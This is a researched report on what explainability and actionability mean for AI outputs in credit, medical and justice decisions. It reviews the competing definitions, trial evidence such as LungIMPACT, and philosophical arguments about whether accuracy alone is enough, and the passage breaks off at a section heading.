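# Explainable and actionable AI outputs in high-stakes decisions: what is required, why, and whether it works

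## How an AI output becomes a decision about a person

Banks, hospitals, employers and public agencies increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) when making decisions about individuals. The AI system takes in data about a person and produces an output, such as a score, label, recommendation or text. Roughly, an output is explainable if people can understand why the system produced it, and actionable if it lets someone find and take a step that improves the result. According to many laws, guidelines and researchers, AI outputs need both properties before anyone uses them in decisions about health, credit, jobs or benefits.

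Such uses are already common. By December 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration had listed more than 1,300 AI medical devices, 1,039 of them for medical imaging (*Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals*, Applied Radiation Oncology, 2026). Over 60% of the US population lives in places that use risk assessment tools to inform decisions about defendants awaiting trial (Liu, Raji and colleagues, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, 2025).

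### From data to outcome

Several steps lie between the data and a change in someone's life, as two cases show. In the first, a bank refuses someone a loan because of their credit score, a number that estimates how likely they are to repay. In the second, a doctor reads a patient's chest X-ray with an AI system's suggested diagnosis on the screen.

| Step | The loan applicant | The patient |
|---|---|---|
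| Data | Credit reports: accounts, balances, late payments | A chest X-ray |
| Model | A scoring formula or a machine-learning model | A model that detects abnormalities in images |
| Output | A score, often between 300 and 850 | A marked region, a label such as "nodule", a priority flag |
| Reader | A loan officer (at some lenders, a fixed rule) | A radiologist |
| Decision | Lend, lend at a higher rate, or refuse | Report the image as normal, or refer the patient for a CT scan |
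| Action | The bank pays out, or sends a refusal | The hospital books the scan and the specialist |
| Outcome | The applicant buys the house, or does not | Treatment starts early, late or never |

The factors that go into the credit score are public. The CFPB's *Understand your credit score*, a guide from the US consumer finance regulator, lists the number and age of a person's accounts, how close the balances are to the credit limit, and how often payments were late. A person has many scores because lenders use different formulas and sources. The output in the medical case is more detailed. The tool described in *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS* produces a second copy of each X-ray that marks the suspicious region and labels the findings. It also moves abnormal cases up the queue.

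A credit score is one input to a lender's decision. VantageScore's *How Credit Scores Work*, from a company that makes such scores, describes them as relative probabilities, meaning that they rank people against each other, while the risk behind a given score shifts with unemployment or house prices. Lenders therefore also look at income, assets and employment. Freddie Mac's *Credit basics* notes that the score can also determine the interest rate and credit limit, so the decision is often more than a yes or no.

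Even a perfectly accurate probability does not settle the decision. *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) argues that a prediction has no impact by itself and needs a decision rule to turn it into a choice. Suppose a bank earns $10 on every loan that a borrower repays and loses $60 on every loan that goes bad. It breaks even when the chance of repayment is 6/7, or about 86%, because 10 × 6/7 = 60 × 1/7. A second bank holds better collateral, so it loses only $40 on a bad loan and breaks even at 80%. Given the same output, an 83% chance of repayment, the first bank would refuse the applicant and the second would lend. An explanation of the model can therefore show the refused applicant why the score was so low, but not why that score led to a refusal.

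When a person decides whether to act on an AI output, the output may change nothing. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot study that gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool to suggest the best employment programme for each jobseeker, and the caseworkers largely ignored it. Another problem arises when a model predicts something other than what the decision depends on. Many US healthcare systems select patients for extra care with a model that predicts future medical costs, because billing records are easy to obtain. Such a model can predict costs well and still do poorly at identifying who is sick. Some models also perform badly at their intended task. When outside researchers checked a widely used warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening condition, they found that it had missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalized patients.

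A faster or better decision does not guarantee a better outcome. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of LungIMPACT, a randomized trial that analysed 93,326 chest X-rays from five English hospital trusts. On randomly chosen days, the AI tool moved abnormal images to the front of the radiologists' queue. The median wait for a report fell from 47 hours to 34. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with the reordered queue and 46 days without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither the time to treatment nor the stage of the cancers changed significantly.

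In the announcement by UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial, principal investigator Nick Woznitza identified the bottleneck as "everything that happens next", including telling the patient and getting them a CT scan and a clinic appointment. In an earlier, smaller study by some of the same researchers, radiographers reported X-rays immediately and sent suspicious cases for a CT scan the same day, and the median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. LungIMPACT tested only the order of the queue, so it does not show whether the AI's findings, or any explanation of them, improved the radiologists' judgement. But it is strong evidence that a quicker output achieves little if nobody has arranged the next step.

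Results in education are similarly mixed. According to Liu and colleagues, a data-driven advising programme at Georgia State University raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points in a six-year randomized trial, but an observational study of Wisconsin's dropout warnings suggested weak or no effects. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, accordingly recommends that hospitals considering an AI tool first ask what decision it changes.

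### What makes a decision high-stakes

The EU AI Act's Article 7 gives the European Commission criteria for adding new uses to the law's list of high-risk systems. They include how severe the harm could be, how many people it could affect, whether those people can reasonably opt out of the outcome, and whether the organisation using the system has much more power, knowledge or money than they do. The Commission must also consider how easily the outcome could be corrected or reversed, and it may not treat harm to health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible.

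The two cases meet these criteria to different degrees. A bank can reverse a refusal, and an applicant who finds a mistake in a credit report can dispute it and apply again, though someone else may have bought the house by then. The harm from a missed tumour is harder to undo. In LungIMPACT, the cancer patients whose first X-ray looked normal to both the AI and the radiologist waited a median of 177 days for their diagnosis. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable over half a million people a year in the United States.

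The applicant and the patient both have little say. The decision-maker can act on the AI output or set it aside, while the people affected can only respond, appeal or contest, as Liu and colleagues observe.

### Why modern models are black boxes

Some models are simple enough that anyone with patience can retrace how they produced a score, such as a short decision tree or a formula that adds and subtracts points for a few facts about the applicant. Deep neural networks are the kind of model behind most image recognition and all of today's chatbots. Their inner workings are often incomprehensible even to experts, according to *What explainable AI is, why it matters*, an essay on the AI policy website of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation.

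The makers of such a model know how they trained it and how often it is right on test cases, but not why it gave this patient this label, even though they can inspect every number in it and every calculation it performs. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) gives two reasons why inspecting them does not help. There are far too many calculations for anyone to survey, and a single calculation has no meaning that a person could state, because the numbers it multiplies and adds do not stand for "late payment" or "shadow on the left lung". An automatic training process, not a person, set those numbers by adjusting them repeatedly until the outputs fitted the examples.

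As a result, mistakes are hard to foresee. Buijsman gives the example of Tesla's driving software, which mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the highway. People can understand the error afterwards, because the moon is round and yellowish, but they discovered it only when the software encountered a real moon.

Researchers have made some progress in understanding what happens inside models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports training Claude to translate its internal numbers into readable text. Such work gives AI specialists new information, but a radiologist with a queue of X-rays still sees a label and a marked region.

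Lenders in the United States also use black-box models in credit decisions, according to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026). A lender must tell a refused applicant the "principal reasons" for the decision, but a black-box model does not contain reasons in a readable form, so someone has to extract them.

### Who wants an explanation, and for what

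The developer wants to find faults in the model. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted which intensive-care patients would die in hospital. A closer look showed that a visit from a priest was among its strong predictors. The predictions may well have been accurate, but they would have gone wrong as soon as the hospital changed its chaplaincy hours. A developer who knows that the model relies on this variable can remove it.

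According to *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018), decision-makers need help in deciding whether and how to act on an output, and in justifying the action afterwards. A radiologist may want to check that a suggested diagnosis rests on something medically relevant rather than, say, a hospital's label in the corner of the image. A loan officer may have to defend a refusal to a manager.

The affected person receives an explanation after the decision has been made. The refused applicant wants to know whether the bank relied on a mistake, what would have to change for the next application to succeed, and whether there are grounds to contest the refusal. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) (XAI means "explainable AI") also counts organisations in this group, such as consumer associations that act for many applicants at once.

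Finally, auditors and regulators assess whether the whole system complies with legal, ethical and business standards. They often need rigorous documentation, which *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns can conflict with the simplicity that end users want. For example, a table showing how two hundred variables affect the score might satisfy an auditor but would not help the applicant.

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), an interview study of organisations, found that engineers and data scientists were by far the main users of explanations of individual outputs, which they relied on to check models before release. Few of these explanations reached the people who used the outputs or were affected by the decisions.

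### Following advice and rejecting it

If a human makes the final decision, the value of an AI system depends on when that human follows its advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines the usual terms for this. Overreliance is accepting wrong advice, underreliance is rejecting correct advice, and appropriate reliance is the ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice and act accordingly.

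Suppose an AI system reads ten X-rays and gets eight right. A radiologist who relies on it appropriately accepts those eight readings and overrules the other two. A colleague who accepts all ten will still be right eight times, which may be better than working alone, but the colleague is complying with the system rather than judging its readings, and two patients get wrong readings as a result. Reliance in this sense is behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, so a doctor who distrusts a tool may still follow it for lack of time.

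*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) reports overreliance on AI in a survey of 33 physicians. Half of them trusted the false AI diagnoses included in the survey, even though the diagnoses came with explanations. Buijsman cites an experiment that found underreliance when people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. The AI system was right 86% of the time. People were right 55.5% of the time without it and 53.9% with it, because they kept their own first answer in 72% of the cases where they disagreed with the system.

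Which of the two has occurred is much harder to tell in a working hospital. LungIMPACT included 53 cancer patients whose X-rays the AI had flagged as abnormal but whose radiology reports mentioned no abnormality. They waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days for patients when both the AI and the report identified an abnormality. Some of these cases may reflect underreliance, but the tool also raised many false alarms. Among the X-rays on which the AI and the report differed, expert reviewers rejected 11,284 of the tool's 19,215 "opacity" findings (pale patches on the lung), so a radiologist who had learned to discount that label would have been right more often than not.

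### The claim and its three parts

This report examines the widely supported claim that responsible use of AI in high-stakes decisions requires outputs that people can understand and act on. An essay on the OECD's website states that decisions by AI systems "must be understandable, verifiable, and accountable", and adds that even an accurate explanation fails if its audience can neither understand it nor act on it. Wagner and Schlippe surveyed 33 physicians, and 88% agreed that it is important for AI to explain a diagnosis.

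The claim that AI outputs used in high-stakes decisions should be explainable combines three claims that need different kinds of support. The moral claim is that institutions should not make serious decisions about people using outputs that nobody can explain, either because they owe those people reasons or because unexplained decisions are worse. The technical claim is that someone can produce explanations that reflect what the model did and that a doctor or a loan applicant can follow. The empirical claim is that giving people these explanations improves decisions.

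A person can accept one of these claims and doubt another. Buijsman defends the moral claim but thinks the explanations now available typically fall short of what it requires. Others reject the moral claim and hold that a sufficiently accurate system needs no explanation. A person could also believe that a bank owes the applicant its reasons even if those reasons never changed a decision.

The empirical claim, that explanations improve decisions, is the easiest to take for granted. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) worry in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that much research into the workings of neural networks has had little practical impact, and propose judging it by the concrete decisions it makes possible. Practitioners report similar trouble. *Position* (2026), a paper on the foundations of explainability research, presents a survey in which 38.2% of respondents could not fit explanations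 into their workflow and 44.1% struggled to communicate outputs to decision-makers. Such surveys record what people find difficult or important. To test whether explanations improve decisions, researchers have to give explanations to some decision-makers but not others, and compare how often each group decides correctly.

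## What "explainable" means: the competing definitions

Testing whether explanations improve decisions requires defining what counts as an explanation. Researchers define it in many ways, and even their basic vocabulary varies. Some distinguish "interpretability" from "explainability", while others use the two words interchangeably. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, traces these differences to the intuitions of particular disciplines rather than to any shared theory. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) draws on 15 interviews with people from industry and academia. In ten of them, interpretability meant understanding the model itself, including its inner workings, regardless of its output, and explainability was the broader term.

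What counts as success under each definition matters more than the choice of word. Some definitions require that a person can follow the model, while others require that a particular person has understood something, and the same explanation can meet one standard and fail the other.

### Can a person follow the model?

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separates transparency, which means understanding how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which means extracting useful information from a model after training. Transparency comes in three forms:

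- **Simulatability:** a person can take the input and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation to the output.
- **Decomposability:** each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning that a person can grasp.
- **Algorithmic transparency:** people understand the training process well enough to prove things about it, for example that it will always settle on the same solution.

A simple type of model does not guarantee any of this. Logistic regression adds up weighted factors, and FICO gives interpretability as one reason for using it to train its credit-score models. But nobody could work through a formula with ten thousand factors, and Lipton argues that a compact neural network may be more transparent than a very deep decision tree. The weights can also mislead. In a model of flu risk, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk depending on whether the model also includes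 old age, infancy and weak immune systems.

A post-hoc explanation might tell a doctor that the model labelled a tumour malignant because the tumour resembles certain others. This can help even if the model remains a black box. As Lipton points out, people are explainable only in this post-hoc sense, since nobody can work through the calculations in a loan officer's brain.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, sets a stricter standard. An interpretable model has a restricted form that makes it useful to someone or fits what experts know about the subject, such as a credit score that can only fall as late payments increase. The model is its own explanation. Most researchers use "explanation" to mean a second model that imitates a black box. Rudin argues that this second model must be wrong somewhere, because a perfect imitation would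 make the original unnecessary. If the two agree on 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong for one person in ten. Rudin would rather call such imitations "summaries of predictions".

### Has a person understood?

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) define interpretability as a system's ability to explain or present what it does in words people understand. They concede that a formal definition of explanation remains elusive, and propose measuring success at three levels of realism.

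At the most realistic level, experts do their real work, such as diagnosing patients, and researchers measure whether the explanations improve the results. Researchers should also compare these explanations with ones written by people. The middle level uses simpler tasks, often with lay participants, who might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output for a new input, or say what would have to change to get a different output. The third level involves no people. Researchers instead measure a proxy, such as how few factors a model uses, which makes sense only if earlier experiments have shown that the proxy tracks human understanding.

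*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) bases its account on how people explain things to each other, drawing on more than 250 publications, mostly from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. It treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question. Why-questions are contrastive, meaning that people want to know why one thing happened rather than another. If someone asks why a program labelled an image a spider rather than a beetle, "it has eight legs" is enough, and the answer need not mention eyes or wings. Similarly, the right answer for a refused loan applicant depends on the contrast they have in mind. They may want to know why the bank refused them rather than approved them, why it refused them but lent to a colleague, or why it refused them now but lent to them two years ago.

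In Miller's account, good explanations are also selective and social. People expect one or two causes rather than all of them, and the explainer chooses those causes according to what the listener already believes. Statistics alone rarely satisfy people. A loan applicant who is told "people like you often default" still wants to know why. By this standard, much of the output of explainability software, such as a complete list of causes, becomes an explanation only when someone picks out the causes that answer the listener's question.

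Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, call a model explainable to a given audience if it provides details or reasons that make its functioning clear or easy for that audience to understand. A logistic regression can therefore be transparent to a statistician but need charts or other aids for a lay reader. They also list nine goals of explainability research and the main audience for each. Fairness, for example, matters most to regulators and the people affected by a decision, while data scientists want to know whether a model will work in a new setting.

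### Four principles from NIST

The US standards institute NIST tried to combine these concerns. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a system meant to be explainable should satisfy four principles:

- **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes. This sets no standard of quality.
- **Meaningful:** the intended recipients understand the explanation.
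- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how it works.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only in the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The third principle concerns the accuracy of the explanation, which is separate from the accuracy of the output, since a system can give a correct output with a false explanation or a wrong output with a true one. This principle also conflicts with the second, because the most complete explanation is rarely the clearest. Phillips and colleagues do not specify how to balance the two, because the balance depends on the audience and the purpose. The fourth principle covers when a system should decline to answer. For example, a program that identifies birds should decline when given a picture of an apple.

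### What the explanation is about

People who agree on a definition can still be explaining different things. A local explanation covers one output, and a global explanation covers the model's behaviour as a whole. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that a rejected loan calls for a local explanation, while the search for bias calls for a global one. One may be available without the other. Speith (2022) observes in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* that a decision tree can be too large to understand as a whole even though anyone can trace its path for a single case.

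An explanation of the model may also leave out much of the decision. *A comprehensive taxonomy for explainable artificial intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2023) defines an AI system as one or more models plus any processing before and after them. Rules and people outside the system then turn its output into a decision. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Its score leaves out how serious the current crime is, so judges have to combine the two themselves, and even a perfect explanation of the score would not explain the decision they reach.

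Finally, the cause of an output differs from a reason that justifies it. A justification, as Miller uses the term, explains why a decision is good without necessarily describing how anyone reached it. "People with high card balances repay less often" might justify a refusal even if the model ignored the applicant's balances. Conversely, the priest's visit that helped one model predict deaths in intensive care was a cause of its outputs, but no doctor would accept it as a reason to change a patient's treatment. An applicant may need to know the cause to find out whether the bank relied on a mistake, and the justification to judge whether the bank's policy is acceptable.

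Legal usage is broader still. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, count at least five definitions of explanation in the literature and choose the one they consider closest to the law's. Under that definition, an explanation answers explicit or implicit questions in a way that helps the audience understand, and it need not be about causes.

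### Faithful or merely plausible

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the output, including any bias in the model, and plausible if people find it convincing. Sovrano and colleagues say a faithful explanation should cite only factors that influenced the output, omit none of those factors, and cover the model's full rationale.

A simple model can match another model's outputs but give the wrong reasons for them. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. In the US data that Rudin discusses, race is correlated with both, so a simple model that imitates one of these could reproduce most of its outputs while giving race as the reason. Rudin argues that the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it built a simple model of COMPAS scores that included race and concluded that COMPAS itself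 depended on race. COMPAS may have used only age, criminal history and other factors correlated with race. That would change what a defendant should challenge, though it would not settle whether the tool is fair.

Lipton warns that developers who try to satisfy users' subjective demands may produce "misleading but plausible explanations", deliberately or not. He notes that people do the same, and that admissions officers, for example, have cited "leadership" or "originality" in ways that disguised racial or gender discrimination. Miller observes that a convincing explanation may serve a company better than the true one if the company wants to win trust, whereas the person asking wants to understand the decision.

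A faithful explanation may not be useful. An applicant can't act on a faithful explanation that the bank would have approved someone ten years younger. *Position*, the paper on the foundations of explainability research, gives the example of a heat map that correctly marks a breast lesion the radiologist has already found but adds nothing about risk factors, the diagnosis or what to do next.

### One refused loan, two explanations

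Suppose a bank lends only if the chance of repayment is at least 86%, and its neural network estimates an applicant's chance at 83%. The bank writes to the applicant that it refused the loan mainly because their card balances were too close to the limits. It took this reason from a simpler model that imitates the network. But the network gives balances almost no weight and relies mainly on how often people have recently applied for credit, which tends to go with high balances.

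A second bank uses a points formula with twelve factors. It refuses the same applicant and sends them the complete formula, filled in with their data.

| Standard | Letter about card balances | Complete formula |
|---|---|---|
| Lipton: transparency | Fails: nobody can work through the network | Passes: a patient reader can recalculate the score |
| Rudin: interpretable model | Fails: it summarises an imitation | Passes |
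| Miller: contrastive, selective, social | Right form, wrong cause | Right causes, but no selection or contrast |
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues: clear to an audience | Clear to the applicant, but too little for an auditor | Clear to an auditor, but not to most applicants |
| Phillips and colleagues: meaningful | Passes | Fails for most applicants |
| Phillips and colleagues: explanation accuracy | Fails | Passes |

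For Doshi-Velez and Kim, how well the letter explains the decision depends on the task readers are given in the experiment. Readers who learned from the letter that high balances lead to refusal could predict many of the network's outputs, because applicants with high balances also tend to have more recent applications. But they would do badly if asked what the applicant should change, because they would suggest paying off the cards, which would hardly move the score.

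The second bank could improve its explanation by naming the one or two factors on which this applicant scored furthest below someone it would have approved. That explanation would be true, short and contrastive, and an auditor could check it against the formula. The first bank would find this harder because it would first have to establish what its network responded to. Neither bank has told the applicant why it set its approval threshold where it did.

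### A field without agreed foundations

Several researchers have tried to organize these definitions and the methods built on them. Speith reviewed eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 that classify explanation methods, and knew of six such classifications from 2021 alone. The papers sort methods by how they work, by what they produce, by more abstract properties, or by a mixture of these. They shared only a few distinctions, such as local versus global explanations, and sometimes put the same method in different categories. Schwalbe and Finzel merged the terms from more than 50 surveys into a single scheme, with separate definitions for explicability, explainability, transparency, interpretability and comprehensibility. Their definition of interpretability also requires that people understand the model's purpose, which Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' definition does not.

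The disagreement continues in recent work. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) describes the definition, requirements and metrics of explainability as "overloaded". *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) finds that some scholars limit explainability to the factors that influence an output, while others include everything that makes a system easier to understand. Policy writing can define the term even more broadly. The essay on the OECD's website, *What explainable AI is, why it matters*, includes accountability and trustworthiness among the concepts that explainability involves. By that standard, a system that people understand well could still fall short of being explainable because nobody is responsible for its mistakes.

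*Position* argues that this confusion has held the field back. Its ten authors, who include Rudin, find no consensus even on what an explanation is. They used a language model to answer yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these papers, 77% proposed new methods, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. About 56% reported testing faithfulness, and 11% included a user study. These figures are approximate, because the authors checked only 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. The sample also excludes human-computer interaction conferences, where user studies are more common.

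Tests for faithfulness also measure different things, so a method can pass one and fail another. One test scrambles the model's parameters to see whether the explanation changes, another alters the inputs that the explanation marks as important, and a third retrains the model without those inputs. In the paper's survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, 23.5% either did not evaluate faithfulness or assumed it.

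One could reply that useful methods often come before theory, as they did in deep learning. The paper responds that progress in deep learning could be measured by how well models predicted on shared tests, and that explainability has no equivalent measure. Still, about three quarters of those surveyed said that explanations had helped them significantly or moderately. People who found explanations useful may have been more likely to respond, but some uses, such as finding bugs, evidently do not require an agreed definition. A definition matters more when one party has to prove to another that it has explained itself.

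### What a bare demand for "explainability" leaves open

A law that requires AI outputs to be "explainable" without defining the term puts the bank in that position and lets it choose the standard. The letter about card balances would probably be its cheapest option. The letter is short, polite and easy to understand, and a regulator who objected that it was false would be relying on a requirement that isn't in the law. The law would also allow the bank to send every applicant a formula that few could understand.

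Lipton advises researchers to give a specific definition whenever they make a claim about interpretability, and the same advice applies to legislators. A usable rule would specify who must understand the explanation and whether it covers one output, the model or the whole decision. It would also specify what the explanation is for, since this determines how faithful it has to be. Lipton suggests that if people are to contest decisions, explanations must make falsifiable claims, and there must be a way to change the decision when those claims are shown to be false. The applicant who received the letter could check the balances but not whether they had affected the decision. The standard may be lower for other purposes. *Position* accepts that faithfulness may be unnecessary when a user only wants to know whether to rely on a particular output.

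Rudin and NIST both hold that no one kind of explanation suits every field or user, so a rule can specify what an explanation must achieve without prescribing its format. A rule for loans might require the lender to tell applicants which facts lowered their score the most, to show an auditor that changing those facts changes the score, and to disclose the cut-off it applied.

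## Is accuracy enough? The arguments for and against requiring explanations

Even a precisely defined requirement for explanations could be a bad rule if black boxes are more accurate than models people can follow, because banning them would lead to more missed tumours and mistaken refusals. Opponents therefore want institutions to use whatever gets decisions right most often. Some defenders reply that explanations help people make the right decisions, while others argue that institutions owe people reasons regardless of the results.

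### Treatments that doctors cannot explain

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that accuracy should come first in medicine:

1. Doctors often know from tests that a treatment works without knowing why.
2. In a field with such gaps, test results are a better guide than theories about causes.
3. With a less accurate model, doctors miss some diseases and order some unnecessary tests.
4. Hospitals should therefore choose models for their tested accuracy, even when nobody can explain the outputs.

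Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons used to treat breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this made the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false.

London requires more than accuracy, although Buijsman takes London to mean that nothing else matters. Under London's conditions, a hospital should use a model only for the task it was tested on, compare it with standard care in trials that measure patients' health, and keep checking it afterwards. A good score on old X-rays would not be enough. In LungIMPACT, for example, the AI tool shortened the wait for a report but did not clearly shorten the time to a cancer diagnosis.

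The third premise matters only if requiring explainability reduces accuracy. Buijsman cites four studies that found no clear trade-off between the two. *Putting explainable AI in context* reports Rudin's stronger claim that an interpretable model could in principle replace any black box. Where that is true, London's argument is no reason for a hospital to prefer the black box.

The comparison with drugs is also imperfect. *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) points out that aspirin works the same way year after year, while many algorithms change as they take in new information. People decide how an algorithm works and could have decided otherwise, whereas how aspirin works is a fact of nature.

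London discusses a harder case, a model that estimated patients' risk of dying from pneumonia. It rated people with asthma as lower risk than other patients because hospitals sent those with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. Its developers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London replies that the black box correctly predicted the risk of death under normal care, and that the mistake would be using it to decide who needs care. This is fair, but the model would have scored well on a test that only compared predicted deaths with recorded deaths. Someone still has to notice that a low predicted risk doesn't mean a patient needs less care, and a readable model makes that easier.

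The argument also doesn't carry over neatly to loans. Doctors can't explain how lithium works because nobody has discovered it yet, but a bank that can't explain why it refused a loan chose to use the model that made the decision.

### Reliability as a reason to believe

A doctor who cannot explain an output may still have good reason to believe it. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend this view, which they call computational reliabilism:

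1. People have good reason to believe a result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time.
2. Experts can establish that a medical AI system is such a process without following its calculations.
3. Doctors can therefore have good reason to believe an output that nobody can explain.

Four kinds of evidence support the second premise. Developers compare the system's results with known solutions and experimental data, check that the results don't depend on a quirk of the model, look at the record of earlier uses, and ask experts in the field to judge it. If a system that calculates chemotherapy doses passes these checks, the doctor can believe that the dose it gives is correct.

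Durán and Jongsma add that explanations don't solve the problem they are meant to solve. A heat map that supposedly shows how a black box works comes from a second algorithm, which the doctor also needs a reason to trust. This is a good objection to post-hoc explanations, but it has much less force against an interpretable model, which needs no second algorithm to explain it.

They conclude that reliability is "necessary but not sufficient" for acting on a result, which is a narrower claim than "accuracy is enough". Suppose an algorithm detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. Some doctors would consider it safer to give antibiotics at once, and others to wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Doctors who believe the same output can disagree about what to do, so they still have to deliberate.

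Véliz and colleagues doubt that belief and action can be separated so easily. An algorithm that recommends a course of chemotherapy may contain a judgement about how much pain a longer life is worth, and if the algorithm is a black box, neither doctor nor patient can see that judgement. Durán and Jongsma propose that the system rank several suitable treatments, with their risks and side effects, so that the patient can choose. This helps, but the ranking may still favour survival over comfort.

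A reliable algorithm can also become unreliable when conditions change. Véliz and colleagues imagine an algorithm that has learned, correctly, to diagnose more serious cancers in patients who live near a toxic factory. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the algorithm may keep recommending unnecessary surgery for people from that postcode. This overtreatment is hard to spot, because once surgeons have removed a tumour, no one can observe whether it would have stayed harmless. A doctor who could see the postcode's influence could at least ask whether it was still relevant. Even without such changes, reliability is an average, so an algorithm can be reliable overall and still be wrong about a particular patient. *From understanding to justifying*, a later statement of the theory, explicitly tolerates occasional errors.

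### Finding bias and error by other means

According to Buijsman's summary, the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that nobody needs to explain a model, because people want explanations for three purposes and other methods serve each one. The first purpose is to justify believing an output, and in her view the model's reliability does that. The second is to detect discrimination, which can be done by comparing the model's outputs across groups. Developers can also correct bias without explaining how the model works. The third is to settle disagreements between a person and a model, for which it is enough to know which facts the model took into account.

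The point about discrimination is largely right. A regulator who wants to know whether a bank refuses more women than men with similar finances should look at statistics on the bank's decisions, because an explanation of one refusal would reveal little. But a refused applicant can't learn from those statistics whether a mistake in her file led to the refusal.

The point about disagreements is weaker. Buijsman objects that people in experiments were told even more than Krishnan asks for, namely how much each fact counted, and their decisions improved little or not at all. A radiologist who sees no tumour where the model has flagged one learns almost nothing from hearing that the model considered the whole image.

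### A double standard for machines

Human decision-makers are not transparent either. A loan officer who refuses an application can give reasons, but may have come up with them afterwards. Durán and Jongsma cite Zerilli and colleagues, who reject two assumptions behind many demands for explainable AI: that AI must be more transparent than human decision-makers, and that anyone can effectively inspect human decisions. On this argument, if we accept unexplained judgement from people, it is arbitrary to demand more of a model that is at least as reliable.

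Buijsman concedes that people explain themselves imperfectly but thinks their explanations are still useful, because colleagues can judge whether the reasons make sense. Giving and checking reasons also takes effort, and people would probably not bother in serious matters if it didn't improve decisions. That second argument is a guess about how the practice arose, but the first doesn't depend on it. A manager can ask a loan officer a follow-up question and overrule a bad answer, even if the officer's account of the original decision was partly invented.

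The double-standard objection succeeds against anyone who demands a complete account of a neural network but accepts "clinical experience" from a doctor. It doesn't show whether to make the standards equal by asking less of models or more of people. US lenders must give refused applicants the principal reasons whether a person or a model assessed them, so a lender that asks to be excused because its model is a black box is asking for a lower standard for the model than for a person.

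### How an accurate model can lead to worse decisions

All of these arguments assume that a more accurate model leads to better decisions. Buijsman accepts, for the sake of argument, that only outcomes matter, and attacks that assumption:

1. In high-stakes settings, a person usually stands between the output and the decision.
2. Without explanations, people struggle to tell right outputs from wrong ones.
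3. Without explanations, it is also harder to find out why a mistake happened and prevent the next one.
4. A more accurate black box can therefore lead to worse decisions than a less accurate system that people can understand.

Simple arithmetic shows how this could happen. Take decisions with only two options, such as whether or not to refer a patient. Let *a* be the share of the model's outputs that are right, *r* the share of right outputs that the doctor accepts, and *s* the share of wrong outputs that the doctor rejects. The share of correct decisions is then:

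*a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *s*

Suppose a black box is right in 90% of cases, and a doctor accepts 85% of its right outputs and rejects 30% of its wrong ones. The doctor then decides correctly in 79.5% of cases. An explainable model is right in only 86% of cases, but its explanations help the doctor accept 93% of its right outputs and reject 50% of its wrong ones, so the doctor decides correctly in 87% of cases. If the explanations had not changed the doctor's behaviour, that figure would have been 77.3%, and the black box would have been the better choice. The explainable model is better only if its explanations improve the doctor's rates of accepting right outputs (*r*) and rejecting wrong ones (*s*) enough to offset its lower accuracy.

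The formula also shows that it is hard to improve on a good model by overruling it. With the model that is 90% accurate, a doctor who rejects 5% of the correct outputs has to catch more than 45% of the wrong ones to do better than the model alone.

#### The hotel reviews

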